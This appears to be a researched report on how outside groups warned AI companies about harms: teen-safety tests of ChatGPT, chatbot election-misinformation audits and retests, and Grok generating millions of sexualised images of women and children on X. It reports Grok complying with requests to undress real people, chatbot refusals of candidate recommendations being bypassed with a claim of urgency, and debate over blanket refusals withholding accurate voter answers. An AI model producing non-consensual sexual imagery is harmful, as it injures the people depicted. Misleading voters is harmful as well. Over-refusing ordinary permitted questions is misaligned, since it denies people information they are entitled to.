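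OpenAI postponed the launch but kept working on the feature. It told the Journal, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that it still believed "in the principle of treating adults like adults" but needed more time. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after she raised concerns about the plan. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false".

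The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely in late March 2026, saying it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. The council had raised similar concerns, so its advice may have had some effect. But staff and investors had also objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), and executives were cutting side projects at the time. The advisers' unanimous opposition had not been enough to stop the plan in January. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

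### Common Sense Media's verdict on ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that switch on when the company knows or suspects that a user is under 18. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025. Its Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

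ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, eating disorders or sexual role-play, and the reviewers judged much of its advice clinically sound. It was less reliable at referring teenagers to someone who could help. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The table shows what share of ChatGPT's answers to those prompts included each kind of help.

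| Help in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own, larger data showed more hotline information reaching under-18 users during the same period. Both findings could be true, because the institute measured how often ChatGPT offered help when a teenager needed it, while OpenAI referred to how often hotline resources appeared. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in answer to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which called for one. Answers like these would raise OpenAI's total without helping anyone in danger. However, the institute ran one set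 of tests before the launch and another after it, so a change to the underlying model between them could also explain its results.

The institute and OpenAI disagreed most sharply about alerts to parents. Testers used more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. The institute sent OpenAI a draft before publication, and the company replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. OpenAI then added this to a help page. The institute checked its records, found that some accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not, and stood by its conclusion.

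ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. That would explain the missing alerts on the most recently linked accounts but not on the older ones. The institute has not published how many accounts were in each group, so readers cannot tell how much of its finding still holds. Either way, the exchange helped parents, who can now find out that the alerts do not work immediately.

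The two sides also disagreed about age detection. For seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched to the teen mode. OpenAI says detection needs several signals and can take up to two weeks. The test shows that a child can go a week without the full protections, but it was too short to show whether ChatGPT would eventually have switched.

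Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it rates, but its assessment in this case was not lenient. OpenAI answered the group's criticisms in detail, which it had not done for CCDH's fictional teenager. However, OpenAI did not offer in its published responses to keep teenagers off ChatGPT in the meantime.

### Subpoenas to critical non-profits

NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had also sent subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence, that year to seek documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. OpenAI sent them as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business.

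One subpoena went to Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand that covered his private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

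Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its critics. Companies routinely use subpoenas to look for such links, and the questions about Musk's money fit this explanation. The requests about a state bill and contacts with journalists are harder to justify that way. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the affair did not "seem great".

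These organisations were campaigning on law and corporate structure, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has subpoenaed anyone for reporting a harmful answer. But fear of reprisal can deter people from reporting, and small groups can rarely afford lawyers. A group that gathers private chats from people in crisis would have to consider whether a similar subpoena could force it to hand over its files.

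## Election errors in chatbots: what changed after testers warned the companies

CCDH's test of OpenAI's form counted replies, so it could not show whether ChatGPT's answers improved. Some groups that monitor elections have also checked chatbots' answers by asking a list of questions about an election, telling the company about the errors, and asking the questions again later. This method suits voting rules because testers can usually confirm the right answer with an official source, and the election sets a deadline for fixing errors.

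### Testing before and after a warning

Retesting a chatbot shows whether it now gives the correct election date or now refuses to discuss the election. A press statement promising improvements may leave this out, because the company chooses what to mention.

A better score after a warning does not prove that the warning caused it, because companies update their models all the time. *AI and Elections* (2026), from the American non-profit States United, tested how well ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries served voters in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. The share of answers with verifiable errors fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google. The second round covered three states instead of six, which may explain part of the fall. If a group had sent both companies a list of errors between the rounds, it could easily have credited the list for the improvement.

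Answers also shift during a campaign. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked the traits that models associated with each candidate. Fortune (2025) reported that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". The researchers cautioned that the news had not necessarily caused such shifts. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) call for continuous tests. These would also make it easier to tell whether an answer improved because a company fixed it or for some unrelated reason.

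A few correct answers may be luck, as with the Kenyan nurse's repeated question, so testers need to ask each question many times. They can also keep some questions secret from the company. If answers improve only on the questions they shared, the company has probably patched those answers without fixing the underlying fault. To show that their warning caused the improvement, testers would need a comparison, such as a similar product whose maker they had not warned.

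### Microsoft's chatbot in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse

AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) examined Bing Chat, now called Microsoft Copilot. Between 21 August and 2 October 2023, the two European non-profits asked it about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, using questions that local journalists and academics helped to write. They collected 5,759 answers and checked 1,374. Of those checked, 416 were accurate, 538 were evasive and 420 contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, retired candidates and invented scandals.

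The last column of the table leaves out the evasive answers and shows how often the chatbot was wrong when it answered directly.

| Language | Answers checked | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |

The chatbot seems to make fewer errors in French than in German only because it evaded more of the French questions. When it answered, it was wrong more than half the time in both languages, twice as often as in English. The researchers asked in French only about Switzerland, so differences between the elections may account for some of these gaps.

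Shortly before the German votes on 8 October, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft its first findings and six of the German questions. Microsoft replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had recently corrected some of the answers. It also advised people to use the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, although the default, which the researchers had tested, was "Balanced".

About a month later, with all three elections over, the researchers asked the six questions again at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. The chatbot now gave correct poll figures for Bavaria. It also correctly described a scandal about an antisemitic leaflet involving Hubert Aiwanger, the state's deputy prime minister, but refused to discuss him when asked a question Microsoft had not seen. It had earlier recommended four Telegram channels for news of the Swiss election, three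 of them extremist or close to it, but now declined to recommend any, replying in English to a question in German.

The chatbot still assigned Swiss candidates to the wrong cantons, and in two of three attempts it still made up a story when asked about corruption allegations against a politician. Some of these answers cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about the chatbot's mistakes as a source.

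AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics concluded that Microsoft was unable or unwilling to fix the problem. The retest was too small to prove that, but it suggests that Microsoft had patched particular answers and not the general fault. Some of those answers may have improved by chance. Before the warning, the chatbot answered a question about the Bavarian polls correctly in three of 12 attempts. At that rate, it would give two correct answers in a row about 6% of the time without any repair.

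### Several chatbots before the 2024 European elections

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, put 400 questions to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT between 11 and 14 March 2024, Nordot reported. The questions were in ten languages and concerned ten EU countries. DRI published the results on 11 April in *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024). Gemini and Copilot each gave 27 wrong or partly wrong answers out of 100. DRI urged the companies to have their chatbots link to official sources instead of writing their own answers.

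*When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* (Democracy Reporting International, 2024) describes the retest. On 22 and 24 May, about two weeks before the vote, DRI asked each chatbot five questions about voting procedure in the same ten languages, including Lithuanian, Greek and Turkish.

| Chatbot | Acceptable | Wrong or partly wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Copilot | 19 | 11 | 20 |
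| ChatGPT-4 | 35 | 14 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 38 | 12 | 0 |

Google had told DRI that it would restrict Gemini's answers, and the retest confirmed that it did. DRI's warning may not have been the main reason. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would limit the election questions its AI products answered. The warning may have hastened the change in Europe or extended it to more languages. The retest did not cover everything voters might ask, since DRI had dropped its questions about political positions. The German newsroom Correctiv found in May that Gemini was still giving inaccurate political information, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024).

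Copilot's errors on voting procedure fell from 21 to 11 out of 50, mainly because it refused more often. It was still wrong in 37% of the answers it gave, compared with at least 42% in the first test. Copilot declined every question in English and Portuguese, but only some in other languages. It told Greek citizens to register, although registration in Greece is automatic. In German, it named the wrong authority and deadline for contesting the result, apparently because it had relied on an article about electing staff representatives in companies.

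OpenAI changed little. ChatGPT still answered almost every question, and a new disclaimer appeared only some of the time. The retest is weaker evidence about ChatGPT's accuracy, because DRI had replaced one of the two versions it first tested with the newly released ChatGPT-4o.

DRI argued that these errors should now be called "disinformation", because a company that knows about false answers and fails to act accepts their spread. The word normally implies an intention to deceive, which a high error rate does not show. Microsoft had evidently tried to reduce its errors, but after the warnings the companies could no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

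### Seven products before the 2026 US midterms

Eight days before the US midterms of 3 November, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) reported on a larger test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The non-profit had commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to put common Google searches to seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

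Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features) averaged about 7%. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district were later than the real ones.

McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Microsoft responded that it had "made improvements to how Copilot responds to election-related questions". Microsoft gave a similar reply in 2023, and only a retest could show what had improved. The non-profit planned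 to keep testing through Election Day, but the two new sets of questions it announced were about election integrity and the results, so they would not by themselves show whether Copilot now gave the right deadlines.

Anthropic disputed the method. The testers had done part of their work through an API, which lets a developer's software send questions straight to a model. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The non-profit answered that it had internally checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable.

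Anthropic's objection is plausible because a company can add protections to its app that are not part of the model. In early 2024, for example, Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to Claude would trigger a pop-up sending American users to the voting information site TurboVote, as Proof News reported. A tester using the API would not see the pop-up. That year, in a test that also used APIs, election officials and other experts rated half the answers from several leading models as inaccurate. The Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) acknowledged that APIs do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots, but noted that other AI services run on them. A voter who uses another company's app built on Claude may get none of the protections in Anthropic's own app.

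Testers have practical reasons to use an API. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used Microsoft's public website, where checks against automated visitors interrupted the testing so often that the two groups could ask only 867 of their 3,515 prepared questions.

A separate test in June 2026 produced a similar ranking. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on questions about voting in ten US states. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of ordinary voter questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%. This doesn't settle the dispute, because these researchers also reached Claude through an API and asked each question only once, both of which they list as limitations. Anyone, including Anthropic, could settle it by asking the same questions through the API and the app on the same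 day and publishing both sets of answers.

### Voters in other countries and languages

The best-documented of these tests took place in Europe and the United States, and evidence from Africa, Asia and Latin America is much thinner. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat about Liberia's election on the eve of the October 2023 vote and got the wrong date, but this was a single informal check. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) mention that their own paper on AI in Japanese politics prompted a debate about whether chatbots reward partisan content, which is a different question from whether companies fix errors after a warning.

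De la Fuente and colleagues found that the share of accurate and complete chatbot answers for voters in the United States fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and that all six models did worse in Spanish. The researchers think the same probably holds for other languages. The gap could well be wider in Swahili or Burmese, since far less text is available to train a model in those languages than in Spanish.

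### Refusal as a fix

Refusing election questions is quick, works even for questions nobody has tested, and removes the risk of giving a wrong date. Democracy Reporting International called Google's blanket refusal responsible because users who get no answer can look elsewhere. But Gemini had given 27 bad answers out of 100 in the first test, so refusing everything also removed up to 73 acceptable ones.

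Whether refusing is better than risking errors depends on how many voters give up after a refusal. At the October 2026 error rate, about six in every 100 answers about voting logistics could have misled someone. If the chatbots had refused all 100 questions and more than six voters had then given up, refusal could have done more harm than the errors. That threshold would be higher for a product with Claude's error rate. These audits did not follow voters, so they don't measure how many give up.

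Unanswered questions also affect some voters more than others. In the 2026 test for Innovating for the Public Good, 32% of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An audit that counts only wrong answers would miss these failures and could even record them as an improvement.

Refusals are also easy to get around. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York, and all five declined. After a reporter posing as a voter claimed to be in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions in its own app to improve such answers, a change that might not show up in tests run through the API.

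Requests for voting recommendations are rare, making up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in the week analysed in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Voters may have few other sources in such contests. A blanket refusal to make recommendations would also rule out uses like that of David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion. Rand told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked a chatbot which candidates suited him best.

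A chatbot can instead give a short answer and send the voter to the official election website. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88% of its answers about polling places, but in only 34% of its answers to other questions. In February 2026, Google began replacing many of its AI summaries on elections with bare lists of links. Before the change, 56% of the summaries mentioned the official site. Afterward, the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the text directing voters to that site disappeared.

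The timing of a refusal also matters. Elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the week Anthropic studied before mid-October, and for more than 5% on Election Day. A voter whose chatbot refuses to answer on Election Day has only until the polls close to find the right office, instead of the weeks they would have had in September.

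## Grok's sexualised images: warnings before and during the harm

In August 2025, fifteen American non-profits warned about the "spicy" mode in Grok Imagine, an image and video generator that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had just released. The mode produced nudity, and xAI was advertising it, whereas the election monitors had reported errors that companies never intended. Less than five months later, xAI's chatbot Grok was posting at least 200,000 sexualised images of women a day on X, the social network that xAI then owned.

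### A warning addressed to regulators

xAI launched Grok Imagine on 4 August. The next day a reporter for The Verge got topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without asking for nudity, and by 7 August anyone could use the tool for free. A week later the coalition sent the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) to state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The signatories included Common Sense Media, as well as Encode and The Midas Project, which both received subpoenas from OpenAI that year.

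The groups described existing harm and predicted more. When they tested the tool on 11 August, the spicy option did not work on photos that users uploaded, but it did work on generated images that could resemble a real person. They warned that xAI could lift this restriction at any moment, which would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

The groups did not explain why they wrote to regulators rather than to xAI, but their argument suggests a reason. They accused xAI of knowingly helping people to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person, genuine or generated, made or shared without consent. An xAI employee had already announced that the spicy mode could "do nudity", so the company did not need outsiders to tell it this. The groups also thought that Musk and his platform tended to remove safeguards in the name of free speech.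 They may therefore have thought that xAI would change the feature only if regulators forced it to.

There is no public evidence that any of the 15 groups also contacted xAI, though some may have done so privately. Sending the company a copy would have taken little effort and made it harder for xAI to claim later that it had not foreseen the harm.

AlgorithmWatch did contact X about a related problem, without success. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes the Berlin NGO's plan to detect accounts that promote nudification tools, which turn photos of clothed people into nudes. AlgorithmWatch asked X for data in June 2025, and X refused with the same wording it had used to reject many other researchers. The NGO complained through X's online form in July and later emailed members of staff, but nobody answered. It also reported a Russian-language post that asked readers whether they had ever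 wanted to see a neighbour or a girl they knew without clothes. X replied that the post did not break its rules. These contacts were about other companies' tools, not Grok, but they suggest that a letter from the coalition would probably not have achieved much.

The forecast came true in a slightly different way, through Grok's public account on X, where users can ask it to alter a picture in someone else's post. During the autumn more and more users asked it to undress women, and the requests multiplied in December. On 28 December an apology for sexualised images of two young girls appeared on Grok's account. Because a chatbot wrote the apology, it does not show that anyone at the company had looked into the matter. The same is true of ChatGPT's assurance to Allan Brooks that it had passed on his report. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests soared.

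On 5 January 2026, Winters (2026) repeated the federation's appeal in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, again only to regulators. Winters wrote that the August tool had been a separate app that made real photos harder to use, but that now anyone could have a stranger digitally undressed in a public feed. He blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company" and asked what would lead to regulatory action if this did not.

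### Three ways of counting

The New York Times based its estimate on posts collected by an analytics company. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

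CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH then scaled these figures up to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period.

AI Forensics had started earlier. Its report *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January.

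| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear or underwear | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | About 3 million | None |
| Estimated total showing children | None | About 23,000 | None |

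The three shares are reasonably consistent, given their different definitions. CCDH's total can include legal and consensual images, such as Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, because its definition covers swimwear and does not depend on consent. Most requests probably concerned someone else, since 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in AI Forensics' sample were replies to other people's posts.

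The figure for children is based on only 101 images. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range. Even 19,000 would average about 1,700 images a day over the 11 days.

X was slow to remove Grok's sexualised images. On 15 January, at least a week after Grok generated them, 29 of the 101 images of children were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that images remained available at their own web addresses even after X took down the posts. A victim who saw that a post was gone could therefore wrongly believe that the image was gone too. The US legal requirement that platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a request had not yet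 taken effect.

### What X and xAI did in January

The table sets each step beside the pressure that immediately preceded it. Most of the dates come from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| Date | Pressure in the days before | Step |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 January | Press reports; French investigation (2 January) | Musk and X say that people who use Grok to make illegal content will face consequences |
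| 8–9 January | Public complaints from victims; the federation's second letter, Bouchaud's report and questions from the British regulator Ofcom (all 5 January); EU order to preserve documents (8 January) | Only paying users can make images through Grok's account on X |
| 14–15 January | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia; Ofcom investigation (12 January); California investigation (14 January) | Grok's account on X will no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing, even for paying users |

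X's first response put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who had uploaded it, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. But AI Forensics found that Grok had complied with simple, direct requests, so users had not needed to trick it. Grok was also posting nearly half a million images a day, and punishing users one at a time would have done little to slow it.

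The restriction to paying users reduced the number of images, but those users could still make them. Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards, so AI Forensics concluded that X had turned the restriction into a source of income.

The step announced on 14 January dealt with the images themselves. X also promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal. The block depends on the law where the user is, so it may not protect a woman whose own country bans the images.

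By 13–14 January, people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of the images that AI Forensics collected, down from about half. The paywall cannot easily explain this lower share. If paying users had wanted the same mix of images as everyone else, the paywall would have cut the number of images by around 78% but left the share unchanged. X had probably started filtering before it announced the change, although paying users may also have made different requests. Firstpost reports an analysis showing that use of the feature peaked on 2 January, before any restriction, so part of the fall in volume may have come from the novelty wearing off.

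### Which pressure worked

So many people and governments pressed X within two weeks that nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them, but the dates rule out some explanations. CCDH's estimate appeared on 22 January, after both restrictions, so it did not cause either. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after X had introduced the paywall but before it announced the ban on revealing images. Bouchaud's report came out on the day Ofcom first contacted X and three days after the French investigation began, so it can hardly have prompted either action.

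X introduced the paywall around the time of Ofcom's deadline. Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain itself, and X answered by then, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Conger and colleagues date the paywall to 8 January and AI Forensics to 9 January. X's reply might show whether it introduced the paywall to satisfy Ofcom, but Ofcom said in a freedom of information response, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026), that the law forbids it to release the exchange.

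X also had a reason not to act. On 6 January its head of product announced that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. Even if the prosecutors are wrong, the record traffic makes it less likely that X would have stopped without outside pressure.

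Governments could threaten X with fines or block it, and X introduced its most effective restriction within days of two countries blocking it. Government action is therefore the most likely cause, though public anger was also growing and neither X nor xAI has explained the decision. Victims and journalists probably had their effect earlier, by making the images a public scandal that governments felt they had to address.

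The August letter had no visible effect on xAI. State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes* describes a letter that 35 attorneys general sent to xAI itself after the January restrictions. They blamed the company's product choices, including the "spicy mode" that the coalition had asked them to investigate in August. They also asked how xAI would stop Grok from making non-consensual intimate images, remove existing ones, and let X users prevent Grok from editing their content. Arizona's attorney general opened an investigation, and California's ordered the company to stop.

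### A tiny safety team and a risk left out

xAI was poorly equipped to handle warnings even if it had wanted them. According to internal documents reported by The Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year, or at least 28 million for each member of the team. X had its own moderators for posts, so these few people did not have to review every report. But somebody had to decide whether Grok should edit strangers' photos in public, and a team this small would have had little time to test the feature or argue against it.

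EU law required X to assess the danger in advance, as OpenAI must do for ChatGPT from January 2027. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". AI Forensics points out that X did name generative AI in general as a significant source of risk.

The safeguards X listed were also poorly suited to Grok. X told the EU that it compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, including fingerprints that victims submit to the service StopNCII. This can catch an old picture when someone reposts it, but not one that Grok has just made, because its fingerprint isn't on any list. By the time a victim could submit the fingerprint, the image would already be public.

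Vergnolle argues that X's reports needed to cover Grok, even if X considers it a separate product, because Grok was either part of X's service or a closely related system. This is convincing for the Grok account that replies to users on X, but less so for Grok's own website and apps, which AI Forensics considers outside the DSA.

### Voices from Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa

Governments outside Europe and North America acted early. India had begun to respond by the time the Consumer Federation of America wrote its second letter on 5 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia quickly blocked Grok. There is much less evidence about what local civil society groups did in these countries. Groups in India and Indonesia may well have warned xAI, X or their own governments, but the best-documented warnings came from American and European organisations.

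The available evidence for South Africa and Brazil is of later reactions, not warnings to the company. Daily Maverick's *Harmscapes* (2026) covers a meeting on information integrity in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in early February. Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town said companies' own safety testing was inadequate and opaque, and called for independent oversight with early-warning systems. Geci Karuri-Sebina of Wits University in Johannesburg also wanted better ways to anticipate harm, but warned against retreating into fear of the technology. Olivia Bandeira of Intervozes, a Brazilian digital rights collective, doubted that regulating the platforms would be enough, and wanted universities and social movements to build an alternative.

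Anja Kovacs, a senior fellow at Research ICT Africa, objected that people treated the harm as a breach of data privacy when it was sexual assault on a massive scale. The classification matters because reviewers may put a privacy complaint in a slower queue than a report of sexual abuse, and may apply different rules to it.

Companies can also miss harms that their definitions leave out. AI Forensics gives the example of an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A nudity filter would let it through, and a reviewer who didn't know the woman's community might see an ordinary portrait. Local groups could explain how such a picture might harm her. The New York Times estimate covered only sexualised images, so it left out this kind of harm.

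### Investigations without a verdict

Ofcom (2026) explained in February why it was investigating how X handled illegal images but not how Grok's separate app made them. British law regulates material that users share with one another, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one person in a private chat, unless it is pornographic. On the same day, Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI.

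Ofcom then audited Grok on X in February and March using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says it found that some accounts without age verification could still see pornography, and that X fixed this at once. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case, setting aside the duties to protect children and concentrating on illegal content. It is still examining how X handles reports and complaints, which could show what happened to the messages from women who asked X to remove their pictures.

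Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. It promised another update before the end of 2026. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The EU's investigation is also unfinished. The European Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 26 January, that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it had submitted a risk report first. Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December. Private lawsuits add further allegations, including that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and omitted industry-standard guardrails.

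Later tests found that the January fix was incomplete. Within about a week of X's announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made some revealing images of women. Grok's app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters tested Grok after the restrictions and found it still sexualised pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented. The January figures are too old to show how Grok behaves now, and regular retests like those of the election monitors would be needed to find out.

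Sexualised images on X may also have fallen partly because people moved elsewhere to make them. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most contained nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who might be minors. The group passed these to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger. Nobody outside the company can count the images people make privately, so the fall on X does not show how many fewer women were affected.

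### The EU ban on nudification tools

A new European ban covers making the images as well as publishing them. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). EU lawmakers had added the ban to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They reached a provisional deal in May, and the amended law entered into force on 27 July with a grace period for the ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

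The ban covers AI systems made to create NCII or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). This second category could include a general chatbot such as Grok. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover.

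The ban could make outside testing more useful. Someone reporting a post under the DSA has to identify a particular item, but a group that finds a tool still producing these images can now argue that the tool itself is illegal. The group would take its evidence to a national market surveillance authority, since these regulators do most of the enforcement. In mid-2026 it was still unclear how they would divide the work with the EU's AI Office, as Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported.

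Enforcement started slowly. Research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament found that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) adds that the one site that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the operators had known its start date for months, and most had evidently decided to wait.

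### X's lawsuit against CCDH

CCDH counted Grok's images while X was still suing it over earlier research. X sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from the platform that showed a rise in hate speech after Musk bought it. X claimed that CCDH had broken X's terms of service by gathering posts automatically, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*.

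Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. Reuters' *Musk's X Corp appeals dismissal of lawsuit against anti-hate group* reports that he called it "evident" that X had sued to silence its critics and punish them for what they said. X appealed, and a hearing was held in autumn 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's claims and that one doubted CCDH could be liable for publishing true information.

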